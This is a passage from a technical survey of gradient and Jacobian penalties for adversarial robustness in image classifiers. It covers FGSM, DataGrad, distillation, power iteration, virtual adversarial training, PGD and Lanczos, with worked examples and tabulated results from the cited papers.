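### The best first-order attack

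Suppose an attacker may add any step v whose norm is at most ε. Write v = εu, where u has norm at most 1. The greatest value of g·u is the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖*, so to first order

greatest loss within ε of x ≈ loss(x) + ε‖g‖*.

The step that attains this maximum depends on the norm, and Lyu and colleagues derived it for every p-norm. Each entry of the step has the same sign as the matching entry of g, and its size is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For p = 2, the step points along g. As p grows, the exponent tends to zero, so the size of every entry approaches ε and the step approaches FGSM. As p approaches 1, the step concentrates on the entry where |gᵢ| is largest.

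In the running example, with the correct logit leading by 2, g is about (−0.358, 0.119, 0):

| Norm that limits the attack | Best step | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | ε(−1, 0, 0) | 0.358 |
| 2-norm | ε(−0.949, 0.316, 0) | 0.377 |
| Maximum norm | ε(−1, 1, 0) | 0.477 |

The rise in loss from an FGSM step, divided by ε, therefore estimates the 1-norm of g. In this example, the estimate is 0.485 for ε = 0.01 and 0.570 for ε = 0.1. The logits are linear, so the excess over the true norm, 0.477, comes entirely from the curvature of the cross-entropy.

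The identity also explains why an attack does much more harm than noise of the same size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the attacker's changes add up across the inputs, while random changes mostly cancel. If all N entries of g have size c, FGSM raises the loss by εNc. Moving each input by ε in a random direction typically changes the loss by only εc√N. The ratio, √N, is about 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

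A fixed limit on the attack leads to a penalty on the norm itself. Many methods square the norm instead, and Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square from a different model of the attacker. The attacker can take a step of any size t, but the model subtracts t²/(2δ) from the attacker's gain. To first order, the net gain is t‖g‖* − t²/(2δ), which is greatest at t = δ‖g‖*, where it equals δ‖g‖*²/2. The attacker takes longer steps where the loss is steeper, so the squared penalty weighs more heavily on those examples.

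### From gradient penalty to adversarial example

Double backpropagation computes the exact derivative of such a penalty with respect to the weights. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (Ororbia, Kifer and Giles, 2016) introduces DataGrad, a method that approximates this derivative using only ordinary backpropagation.

Let R(g) be the penalty and let y be the derivative of R with respect to g. Let M be the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss, with a row for each weight and a column for each input. By the chain rule, the weight derivative of R(g) is My. This product is also the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves along y, so two weight gradients at nearby inputs are enough to estimate it. For each example, the program does the following:

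1. Run backpropagation at x to get the weight gradient and g.
2. Compute y from g. For the 1-norm penalty, y = sign(g). For the squared 2-norm, y = 2g.
3. Form the altered input x̂ = x + φy, where φ is a small constant. With the 1-norm penalty, this is an FGSM example with step size φ.
4. Run backpropagation again at x̂, treating x̂ as a fixed input, to get a second weight gradient.
5. Subtract the first weight gradient from the second and divide by φ.

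The result estimates My. Multiplying it by the penalty strength λ and adding the ordinary weight gradient gives the full training gradient:

(1 − λ/φ) × (weight gradient at x) + (λ/φ) × (weight gradient at x̂).

This is a weighted mixture of training on the clean example and the adversarial one, with equal weights when λ = φ/2. Training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples therefore adds, to first order, a penalty on the 1-norm of g whose strength is half the step size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach the same result directly from the dual-norm identity, since the average of loss(x) and loss(x) + ε‖g‖₁ is loss(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖₁.

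When the penalty strength λ equals the step size φ, DataGrad's clean term disappears and the network trains only on altered inputs. Ororbia and colleagues note that this is the same computation as the method of Lyu's group. That group started from a worst-case problem, choosing weights that minimise the greatest loss an attacker can cause within a fixed distance. They replaced the attacker's problem with its linear approximation, solved it in closed form, and updated the weights on the altered example while holding the perturbation fixed.

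If λ exceeds φ, the weight on the clean example becomes negative. For instance, λ = 0.1 and φ = 0.01 give weights of −9 for the clean gradient and 10 for the adversarial one. This combination is a valid estimate of a strong penalty from a short step. Ordinary adversarial training never uses negative weights, so it can only strengthen the equivalent penalty by taking longer steps, which make the linear approximation less reliable.

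### A finite difference along a fixed direction

Finlay and Oberman apply the same idea to the penalty itself. They approximate the squared length of the loss gradient by

((loss(x + hd) − loss(x)) / h)², where d = g/|g|.

One backward pass gives d. The program then treats d as a constant, evaluates the loss at x and x + hd, and differentiates the formula with respect to the weights in a second backward pass. Where g is zero, it sets d to zero. Finlay and Oberman use h = 0.01. They normalise d so that the step length and the resulting finite-difference error do not depend on the size of the gradient. In DataGrad's squared 2-norm version, the step is 2φg, so it shrinks with the gradient.

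It may seem wrong to hold d constant, since d depends on g and g depends on the weights. But the resulting weight gradient is exact in the limit of small h. Let D be the finite difference inside the square. With d fixed, the weight gradient of D² is

2D × (weight gradient at x + hd − weight gradient at x) / h.

As h tends to zero, D tends to d·g, which equals |g|, and the fraction tends to Md, where M is the same matrix of mixed derivatives as before. The limit is therefore 2|g|Md. The exact weight gradient of |g|² is 2Mg, which equals this limit because g = |g|d. The proof assumes that g is not zero and that the loss has continuous second derivatives near x. A ReLU network satisfies the second condition except at the boundaries between its linear regions.

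Ignoring d's dependence on the weights has no effect because d always has length 1. Any small change in d is therefore perpendicular to d, and so to g, and leaves d·g unchanged to first order. For a finite step, the argument is only approximate because the loss gradient at x + hd may point in a slightly different direction from d. Holding d constant then introduces an error roughly proportional to h. The argument also depends on d pointing along g. If a program fixed some other direction, it would correctly differentiate the slope in that direction, but not the gradient's length.

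For attacks under a maximum-norm limit, Finlay and Oberman replace d with sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. The finite difference then tends to

g·sign(g)/√N = ‖g‖₁/√N,

so the penalty tends to ‖g‖₁²/N. The signs stay constant under small changes in the weights, except where an entry of g crosses zero, so holding d fixed is again harmless.

They describe this as a squared 1-norm penalty and leave the factor 1/N to be absorbed into λ. In the running example, the squared 1-norm is 0.227 and the penalty is a third of that, 0.076, compared with 0.142 for the squared 2-norm. On CIFAR-10, where N is 3,072, a given λ weights the squared 1-norm by only λ/3,072. Anyone who compares λ with the strength of an exact 1-norm penalty, or changes the image size, has to correct for this. Dividing by √N also means that the probe changes each entry very little. With h = 0.01, each CIFAR-10 entry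 moves by 0.00018 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a twentieth of one brightness level.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses an earlier version of the estimator, with h = 0.001 and without squaring the finite difference. Without the square, the total loss is again a weighted sum of the losses on clean and altered examples. At the paper's CIFAR-10 penalty strength of 0.01, those losses have coefficients of −9 and 10 respectively. Squaring multiplies each example's contribution to the weight update by 2D, so examples with a steep loss count for more and those with a nearly flat loss count for very little.

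### What gradient penalties achieved before 2019

The first results were more about accuracy than security. Lyu's group used dropout to train maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. On MNIST, the penalty on the 2-norm of g lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.78%, compared with 0.84% for FGSM training. It also lowered the error of a convolutional version from 0.45% to 0.39%, and that of a small CIFAR-10 network from 12.93% to 12.28%. The group tested robustness only with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the error of the first MNIST network fell from 2.42% to 1.29%, but on CIFAR-10 the error barely changed, from 16.88% to 16.80%.

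Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad against attacks on MNIST, using networks with three hidden layers. Each network faced FGSM examples computed from its own gradients:

| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM, step 0.05 | FGSM, step 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
| DataGrad, 1-norm | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

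DataGrad improved both robustness and clean accuracy, but the test used the same one-step attack, FGSM, as the training. An iterative attack might have found adversarial examples that FGSM missed.

Results in their appendix also suggest that a derivative penalty alone does not explain the gain. If DataGrad only penalised the 1-norm of g, the training step φ would hardly matter at a fixed λ. With λ = 0.01, however, accuracy on FGSM examples of size 0.1, built against an unregularised network, rose from 55.16% for φ = 0.01 to 85.78% for φ = 0.05 and 94.27% for φ = 0.1, the step that matched the size of the test attack. The squared 2-norm version never exceeded 20% in the same test. One likely reason is that its step is not normalised, so it becomes very short once training has made the gradient small.

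Ross and Doshi-Velez instead used double backpropagation to penalise the squared 2-norm of g. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. For each dataset, they chose the λ that gave the best accuracy on FGSM examples built against other networks while keeping clean accuracy within 3% of normal. They compared the penalty with FGSM training at a step size of 0.3.

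The penalised networks were the most robust to large FGSM examples built against other networks, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at step sizes up to 0.3. But the penalised networks were vulnerable to FGSM examples computed from their own gradients, and those examples also fooled all the other networks. On SVHN, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against an attacker with access to the network's gradients. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training nearly tripled it.

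They argue that many adversarial examples built against the penalised networks really do resemble another class. In a pilot study, 11 people looked at altered images that the networks had misclassified as a target class, and named the most plausible label. On MNIST, people chose the target class for 16.4% of the images built against the penalised network, 2.0% of those built against an undefended one and none of those built against a distilled one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. If a change also persuades people, the attack's success is weaker evidence of a fault in the network. But the study was small and did not include adversarially trained networks.

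Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the dual-norm identity. They trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 1-norm and 2-norm gradient penalties, with mixtures of clean and one-step adversarial examples, and with PGD. When they plotted accuracy, vulnerability and gradient size against regularisation strength, the curves for each penalty and its matching adversarial mixture nearly coincided. All the methods, including PGD, gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. These results strongly support the first-order theory at small distances. The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or a little over one brightness level.

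Their main result is that the 1-norm of the loss gradient grows with image size. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit, so a typical weight in a single linear unit with N inputs has size 1/√N. An FGSM attack adds up N such weights, so its effect grows like N/√N = √N. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the 1-norm also grows at this rate in ReLU networks with many layers, almost regardless of architecture. The proof applies only to untrained networks, so they also enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels. After training, the average 1-norm still grew in proportion to √N, although the larger images contained no new information. Accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth, but accuracy began to fall at about the point where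 the growth disappeared.

This growth makes the 1/N in Finlay and Oberman's maximum-norm penalty more important. If ‖g‖₁ grows like √N, then ‖g‖₁²/N stays the same as images get larger, and so does the penalty for a fixed λ, even though an attack with a fixed per-pixel limit does more damage.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the average gradient norm fell on the training set but rose on the test set, and that the gap widened with image size.

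Finlay and colleagues' unsquared estimator raised the median Euclidean change needed to fool a CIFAR-10 network from 0.09 to 0.30 and cut clean error from 4.07% to 3.58%. An FGSM mixture reached a median of 0.19. Adding a penalty on the largest gradient in each batch cut the largest gradient on the test set from 32 to 4, but raised the median only to 0.31. None of these methods helped much against large maximum-norm attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255, the network with the gradient penalty alone misclassified 98% of images.

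Finlay and Oberman describe the earlier evidence as mixed and note that gradient penalties had not matched training on multi-step attacks. The gap was smaller in their own comparisons. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a 1-norm penalty on ImageNet reached 92% of the best robust accuracy from adversarial training.

### When the loss is saturated

A loss is saturated when the network is so sure of the correct class that small changes to the logits hardly affect it. Write J_c for the row of the Jacobian that belongs to the correct class. Because the weights p − y on the rows of J sum to zero, the loss gradient is

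g = sum over the wrong classes k of p_k (J_k − J_c).

The length of g is at most the total probability of the wrong classes times the length of the largest row difference. When that probability is close to zero, g is small even if the rows differ greatly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude from this formula that lowering the ordinary error also protects against attacks, since a larger lead takes a larger change to overcome. But the gradient shrinks exponentially with the lead, while the distance to the boundary of a linear network grows only in proportion to the lead.

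A small loss gradient can make the decision boundary seem much farther away than it is. Finlay and colleagues estimate the distance by dividing the increase in loss needed for an error by the dual norm of the gradient g. With two classes, an error requires a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693. In the running example with a lead of 2, the estimate is 1.50, while the true distance is 0.63. With a lead of 6 and the same Jacobian, the estimate is 88 and the true distance is 1.90. The estimate is too large because it extends a straight line from a nearly flat part of the loss, which becomes much steeper closer to the boundary.

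A network can even lower the penalty without becoming more robust. If training multiplies all the logits by the same factor, the predicted classes and the decision boundary don't change, but the Jacobian grows by that factor. In the two-class case, once the correct logit leads by more than about 1.28, this scaling makes g shorter, because the probability of the wrong class falls faster than the Jacobian grows. The ordinary loss also falls, so on such examples both terms of the training objective favour the scaling. Only examples that the network gets wrong or barely gets right counteract it.

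Defensive distillation produces an extreme form of this effect. It divides the logits by a large number during training, 50 in Ross and Doshi-Velez's comparison of defences. The division is removed afterwards, so the network then works with logits 50 times as large as those it trained with. In the running example, multiplying the logits by 50 raises the lead from 2 to 100 and the Frobenius norm of J from 3.16 to 158. The probability of the wrong class drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and the length of g to about 6 × 10⁻⁴², while the distance to the boundary stays at 0.63.

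Ross and Doshi-Velez observed the same pattern in trained networks. On MNIST and notMNIST, the loss gradients of the distilled networks were often so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and FGSM left the images unchanged. The networks seemed robust to their own FGSM examples, but examples from other networks and a targeted attack both fooled them. The targeted attack follows the gradient of the loss for a chosen wrong class. In the two-class example, the weights in that gradient are close to 1 and −1, so its length is about 158.

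The networks trained with a gradient penalty behaved differently. They gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the undefended networks did, and their gradients for the correct class and for a chosen wrong class were similar in size. The penalty therefore discouraged extreme confidence in these experiments, although its formula does not guarantee this.

They also tried a penalty that does not vanish when the network is confident. It replaces the correct label with equal probabilities for all K classes, so the weights in the gradient become p − 1/K. For a confident two-class network, these weights are close to ½ and −½. In the running example, the gradient has length 1.58 however large the lead becomes. This variant gave slightly lower accuracy under FGSM than the ordinary loss-gradient penalty and sometimes made training unstable.

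## Probing by repeated attack steps

The loss gradient is only one combination of the Jacobian's rows, and it shrinks as the network becomes confident. Searching for the input direction that moves the logits farthest per unit of input change, regardless of which class the movement favours, can avoid both problems. The regulariser then penalises the movement along that direction. Per unit of input change, this movement is the spectral norm if lengths are Euclidean, and another operator norm if they are not.

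The spectral norm also gives a tighter guarantee than the Frobenius norm. Jakubovitz and Giryes's lower bound on the distance to the boundary still holds if the smaller spectral norm replaces the Frobenius norm. In the running example, with a lead of 2, this raises the bound from 0.45 to 0.47. The gain can be much larger with many classes. In a network with 1,000 equal singular values, the Frobenius norm would be about 32 times the spectral norm, so the spectral norm would give a bound about 32 times larger.

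The drawback is that the spectral norm takes more computation to estimate. No single product with J gives the norm, so a program has to search for it, and each search step needs more passes through the network.

### Power iteration

The standard search is power iteration. It starts from some direction u in logit space and repeats two steps:

1. Compute Jᵀu with one VJP and scale the result to length 1. This gives an input direction v.
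2. Compute Jv with one JVP. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm. Scale Jv to length 1 and use it as the next u.

For the example matrix, we start from u = (0.6, −0.6), the weights p − y that cross-entropy would produce if the second class were correct and the network gave it a probability of 0.4. The VJP returns (1.8, −0.6, 0), in the direction v = (0.949, −0.316, 0), and the response Jv has length 2.86. The next round turns v to (0.999, −0.037, 0), with a response of length 2.998. The true spectral norm is 3, and a third round comes within 0.00003 of it.

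Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. Here the squares are 9 and 1, so the part along the weaker direction shrinks ninefold relative to the part along the leading one. When the two largest singular values are close, v takes many rounds to settle, but this hardly affects the norm estimate because both directions give almost the same response. The method fails only if the starting vector has no component along the leading direction, which practically never happens with a random start.

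When the products with J are exact, each step of the search gives only a lower bound on the spectral norm, as a random probe does. The same holds for any (p,q) operator norm if v has p-norm 1. A search that stops early can understate a network's sensitivity, so a low penalty may mean either that the network is insensitive or that the search missed the sensitive direction. A finite-difference estimate can exceed the norm at x if its step enters a steeper region.

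In 2017 Yoshida and Miyato instead penalised the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. In a ReLU network, the product of these norms is an upper bound on the spectral norm of J at every input. The penalty takes very little computation, because the layers' norms don't depend on the data and one power iteration per training update is enough. But Roth and colleagues point out that the bound can be arbitrarily loose. An ideal classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global bound has to cover those sharp transitions, even though no data lie there.

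To train on the spectral norm at a particular x, the program finds v, holds it fixed and differentiates |Jv|² with respect to the weights. If v has converged and the largest singular value is unique, this gives the exact derivative of the squared norm, for much the same reason as in Finlay and Oberman's penalty. If v has not converged, the program reduces sensitivity along v, which may not be the most sensitive direction.

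### Virtual adversarial training

One of the first methods to use this kind of search in training measured changes in the predicted probabilities instead of the logits. Miyato and colleagues proposed it in 2015, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended the experiments and compared the method with random perturbations. The method looks for the step r of length ε that most changes the network's own prediction at x. Because the current prediction replaces the correct label, the method also works on unlabelled data.

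The change is measured by a Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and positive otherwise. At r = 0 the distributions agree, so D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The gradient there, which FGSM would use, therefore gives no attack direction, and the second derivatives are needed to find one.

Let p be the probabilities at x, and suppose that the step changes the logits by δ. For a softmax output,

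D = log(Σ pₖ exp(δₖ)) − Σ pₖδₖ.

For small δ, this is half the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. In matrix form, it is ½δᵀFδ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted distribution reacts to changes in the logits. Since δ is approximately Jr,

D ≈ ½ rᵀ(JᵀFJ)r.

The Hessian of D, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to r, is therefore JᵀFJ. The curvature of the logits does not contribute to it, because D has zero slope with respect to δ at the starting point. The worst direction is the Hessian's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the worst divergence is about ½ε²λ₁.

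In the running example with a lead of 2, F is 0.105 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The leading eigenvector of JᵀFJ is (0.949, −0.316, 0), with eigenvalue 1.05. It differs from (1, 0, 0), the direction that attains the spectral norm, because F gives no weight to changes that raise all logits equally. The search therefore favours the direction that changes the gap between the two logits fastest. F also shrinks as the network becomes confident. With a lead of 6 and the same J, the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 43, to 0.025. Virtual adversarial training therefore has a milder form of the weakness of loss-gradient penalties, since the squared loss gradient would fall by a factor of about 2,300.

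Power iteration on the Hessian needs its product with a direction d. Miyato and colleagues use a finite difference of gradients, and because the gradient at r = 0 is zero, they only have to compute one. By the chain rule, the gradient of D at r = ξd is

J(x + ξd)ᵀ(p(x + ξd) − p(x)).

A forward pass measures how the probabilities change along d, and a backward pass carries that change back to the input. The full procedure for one example is:

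1. Compute p(x) and treat it as a constant.
2. Draw a random unit vector d.
3. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and scale it to length 1. This is the new d. Repeat K times.
4. Set r = εd and treat it as a constant.
5. Add α times the divergence between p(x) and p(x + r) to the training loss, and differentiate with respect to the weights.

One training update takes K + 2 forward and backward passes, including the ordinary one, so K = 1 requires about three times the computation of normal training. For small ε, the strength of the penalty depends only on the product αε², so Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε.

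Both d and −d give the same divergence to second order, so the random start determines which one the search returns. In a two-class network, about half of the perturbations therefore move the input away from the decision boundary. This does not harm a smoothness penalty, but it is one way the method differs from an attack.

Miyato and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy. With all the labels, the method reduced the test error on MNIST from 1.11% to 0.64%, compared with 0.79% for adversarial training under the maximum norm and 0.71% under the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the error from 6.67% to 5.81%. Its greatest success was with few labels, where the penalty also covered the unlabelled images. The table gives test errors without image augmentation. The last column shows results with an added term that rewards confident predictions.

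| Dataset | Best earlier method | Virtual adversarial training | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | 5.43% | 5.77% | 4.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 16.55% | 14.18% | 13.15% |

There is less evidence on robustness. Miyato and colleagues generated virtual adversarial examples from a CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty and from one trained without it, then tested both networks on both sets. The penalised network made far fewer errors on perturbations that left the image recognisable. They did not test PGD. The best ε on CIFAR-10 was large enough to make the images almost unrecognisable, so the second-order expansion explains the method's choice of direction better than it predicts what happens at the end of the step.

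### PGD as power iteration

A PGD attack also alternates forward and backward passes, and Roth and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it performs power iteration. They consider an attacker who may add any step of p-norm at most ε and wants to move the logits as far as possible from their clean values, measured by

|f(x + r) − f(x)|_q.

Their theorem states that adversarial training with this attack is equivalent to penalising the (p,q) operator norm of J(x). It has three conditions:

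- The whole attack ball around x lies within one linear region of a ReLU network.
- The step size of the attack tends to infinity.
- p and q are each 1, 2 or infinity.

An infinite step size is harmless because the projection returns the input to the surface of the ball, at x + εv. After such a long step, the starting position no longer matters, so v depends only on the latest gradient. By the first condition, the logits there have moved by exactly εJv. The gradient of the q-norm at Jv gives a logit direction u, and the backward pass computes Jᵀu. The next v is the vector of p-norm 1 with the greatest inner product with Jᵀu. For p = q = 2, these are the two steps of power iteration. If the attack loss has weight λ, it adds λε times the operator norm to the training objective.

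The attack has to start from a random point in the ball, as in virtual adversarial training, because the distance from the clean logits is zero at x itself and gives no useful gradient there. In practice the step size does not need to be very large. When Roth and colleagues increased it in adversarial training, robustness rose at first and then levelled off, staying level even at very large step sizes.

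For a per-pixel limit and Euclidean output change, the iteration becomes v = sign(Jᵀu), followed by u = Jv/|Jv|. In the running example, starting from (0.6, −0.6), the first v is (1, −1, 0) and the response has length √10, which is already the true norm. However, the (∞,2), (∞,1) and (2,1) norms are NP-hard to compute, so an efficient iteration cannot be expected to find them every time. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2), v = (1, −1) gives the response (1, −2), of length 2.24, and the next v is (1, −1) again. The iteration stops there, although v = (1, 1) gives a response of length 3.61. PGD under the theorem's conditions takes the same steps, so it would stop at the same point. For these three norms, both procedures may find only a lower bound.

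Standard adversarial training also differs from the theorem in its loss. With cross-entropy, the logit direction is p − y at the current input and does not depend on the previous response. In a two-class linear network, this direction never changes, so PGD repeats the FGSM or gradient step and never turns towards the leading singular vector. The Euclidean attack on the example stays at (−0.949, 0.316, 0), with a response of 2.86. This direction is better for an attacker than the leading singular vector because it closes the gap between the logits fastest. With more classes, the relative weights that p − y puts on the logits change between steps, so the attack can turn.

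### Spectra, alignment and robustness

The experiments of Roth and colleagues test whether the equivalence survives outside these conditions. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, ordinary adversarial training and attacks of realistic size. Against this they set a penalty on the spectral norm at each training input, in the form

(λ/2)|f(x + εv) − f(x)|²,

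where v comes from ten rounds of power iteration. Within one linear region, this equals λε²/2 times the squared spectral norm. They found it slightly more stable numerically than a penalty on the exact norm. The probe had the same Euclidean length as the training attacks, 1.75, which they chose as the smallest radius at which almost every attack on an undefended network succeeded. They then tuned the penalty to give about the same clean accuracy as adversarial training.

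| Training | Clean accuracy, seven-layer network | Clean accuracy, wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 83.6% | 91.8% |
| Spectral norm at each input | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Layer-by-layer spectral norms | 81.5% | not tested |

At these settings, the accuracy curves for adversarial training and the spectral penalty nearly coincided on both networks as attack strength increased. Both methods produced far more robust networks than standard training. The layer-by-layer penalty gave little protection despite its lower clean accuracy, and using ten power iterations per update instead of one did not change its results. The pattern was similar on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 with attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel and a matching (∞,2) penalty. Roth and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of adversarial training and the spectral penalty, and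 could shift weight from one to the other without losing robustness.

To see what training had changed, they computed the full Jacobian of the last hidden layer for 200 test images and their attacked versions. Adversarial training and the spectral penalty both reduced the singular values substantially, while the layer-by-layer penalty barely changed them. PGD perturbations pointed largely along the leading singular vectors and aligned less with vectors that had smaller singular values. The alignment also weakened as the attacks grew, as one would expect when the network is no longer linear over the length of the step.

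These results are good evidence that adversarial training works largely by reducing the leading singular values, but weaker evidence that the two defences are equally strong. The main attacks all relied on gradients and had only ten steps, although Roth and colleagues report that more steps did not change their conclusions. An attack that does not use gradients would have helped to rule out gradient masking. The penalty saves no computation, since ten rounds of power iteration take as many passes as ten steps of PGD.

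### Whether one step is enough

Roth and colleagues use the theorem to explain why penalties on the loss gradient and training on one-step attacks protect poorly against iterative attacks. A single backward pass finds the best input direction for a given logit direction. One pass would be enough if it started from the leading logit direction, but with the loss it starts from p − y, which may be far from that direction.

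A network with two inputs and three classes shows how much this can matter. Let the rows of J be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), and let the probabilities be 0.898, 0.1 and 0.002, with the first class correct. The loss gradient is (0.1, 0.006), which points almost entirely along the first input, and the response in that direction is 1.01. Further power iterations raise the response to 1.68, then 2.95, then 3.00. The second input, along which the gradient has only a small component, is also the more dangerous direction, because the boundary with the third class is 2.04 away and the boundary with the second is 2.20 away.

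By contrast, Miyato and colleagues found that extra power iterations in their own search did not lower the test error. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 14.18% for one iteration, 14.19% for two and 14.25% for four. They infer that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was much larger than the second, and warn that other datasets and models may need more iterations.

The two findings are compatible because one concerns test error and the other resistance to attack, and because the matrices differ. Virtual adversarial training weights each class by its probability, so when only two classes are at all likely, JᵀFJ has one dominant eigenvalue and a single iteration nearly finds its eigenvector. More iterations would not help in the three-class example. The weighting makes the divergence five times as sensitive to the first input as to the second, so the search would quickly converge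 on the first input's direction, where the boundary is farther away.

Neither paper isolates the effect of extra steps on robustness. Roth and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 iterations for both adversarial training and the spectral penalty, but reported only the best settings, which used 10.

### Penalties on a Lipschitz constant

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, applied the search from virtual adversarial training to this quantity. The penalty is

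max(0, |f(x + r) − f(x)|/|r| − K),

so it acts only where the measured slope exceeds K. The length of r is random, which lets the penalty act at several scales. Virtual adversarial training is roughly the special case with K = 0, a fixed length and a divergence between probabilities as the measure of output change.

Terjék applied the method to the Wasserstein GAN, an image generator whose critic should have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Earlier attempts to penalise the slope between random pairs of points had worked only on toy data, which Terjék attributes to random pairs rarely coming close to the worst violation. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial pairs gave an FID of 12.96, averaged over ten runs. A one-sided gradient penalty gave 15.42 in the same implementation, and the published figure for the usual gradient penalty was 18.86. On face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, training succeeded,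 but the best FID was 14.65, worse than the gradient penalty's 8.69.

The search in these experiments started at distance ξ = 10 from x and took one step, so it was not really local. For a critic with a single output, the gradient of |f(x + r) − f(x)| at the starting point is plus or minus the critic's gradient there. The method therefore probes x along a direction computed at that point rather than at x, so the gains cannot be attributed to a better estimate of the derivative at x.

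Terjék also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 4,000 labels. Measuring the change in the logits instead of the probabilities raised test accuracy from 82.46% to 83.54%. The gain is small, and the comparison also changed how the step length was chosen. Terjék did not test either version against attacks.

### Exact products and faster searches

Johansson, Engsner and colleagues use exact Jacobian products instead of finite steps in *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022). In a ReLU network, they record which units are active at x, then send v forwards or u backwards through the layers with all biases set to zero and each unit kept on or off as recorded. Batch normalisation rescales values using the statistics of the current batch, which would make each output depend on the other images, so they freeze those statistics while they compute the penalty.

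The word "exact" refers to the quantity being estimated, but the program uses only one power iteration per update, so the estimate is a lower bound. On a small network, the estimate was much closer to the true norm than the product of the layers' norms was, and it took about a hundredth of the time needed to compute the norm from the full matrix. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters and FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing.

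| Penalty | CIFAR-10 | KMNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.59% | 94.36% | 90.35% |
| Weight decay | 89.94% | 95.58% | 90.64% |
| Layer-by-layer spectral norms | 89.37% | 95.72% | 90.66% |
| Frobenius norm, random probes | 90.21% | 96.39% | 91.00% |
| Spectral norm at each input | 90.20% | 96.61% | 91.10% |

Penalising the norm at each input clearly works better than penalising the layer-by-layer bound on the two simpler datasets. On CIFAR-10, the runs varied by about 0.6 points, so we can conclude little from the differences between penalties.

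No penalty was the most robust across both datasets and all attacks, though the spectral penalty lost the least accuracy to PGD on KMNIST with a limit of 32/255 per pixel. Johansson and colleagues also estimated each image's distance to the nearest decision boundary by sampling random points on spheres around it. On KMNIST, weight decay produced distances as large as the Jacobian penalties did, but left the network much more vulnerable to attack. They conclude that larger regions around the data do not by themselves mean better protection. Part of the discrepancy may arise because random sampling can easily miss a narrow range of directions in which the boundary is close.

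Power iteration keeps only the latest vector, whereas the Lanczos algorithm keeps all of them and finds their best combination. After n products with JJᵀ, it has n perpendicular vectors and a small n × n matrix, whose leading eigenvector gives the weights of that combination. In the running example, two products give the spectral norm, 3, exactly, because two vectors span the whole space of logits.

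Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, compared the two searches as penalties on ResNet-18. They started with two iterations and doubled the number each time the learning rate dropped, up to 16. They applied the searches to the Jacobian and to a 3,072 × 3,072 Hessian with respect to the inputs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

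| Training | Jacobian, CIFAR-10 | Jacobian, CIFAR-100 | Hessian, CIFAR-10 | Hessian, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.3% / 0.0% | 73.7% / 0.0% | 93.3% / 0.0% | 73.7% / 0.0% |
| Power iteration | 75.9% / 45.6% | 37.4% / 20.2% | 70.2% / 34.8% | 43.1% / 17.3% |
| Lanczos | 75.6% / 45.7% | 38.2% / 21.1% | 73.4% / 38.5% | 46.2% / 19.6% |

For the Jacobian, Lanczos and power iteration give almost the same results. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the small size of JJᵀ, which has only 10 or 100 rows here, so power iteration works well. For the much larger Hessian, Lanczos improves robust accuracy by 2 to 4 points over power iteration. It takes no measurable extra time, since each iteration of either method on the CIFAR-10 Hessian added about 14 seconds to an epoch that took 60 seconds with a random probe. There is therefore little reason to prefer power iteration for large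 matrices, but it is simpler and seems to be enough for an ordinary classifier's Jacobian.

### Other targets

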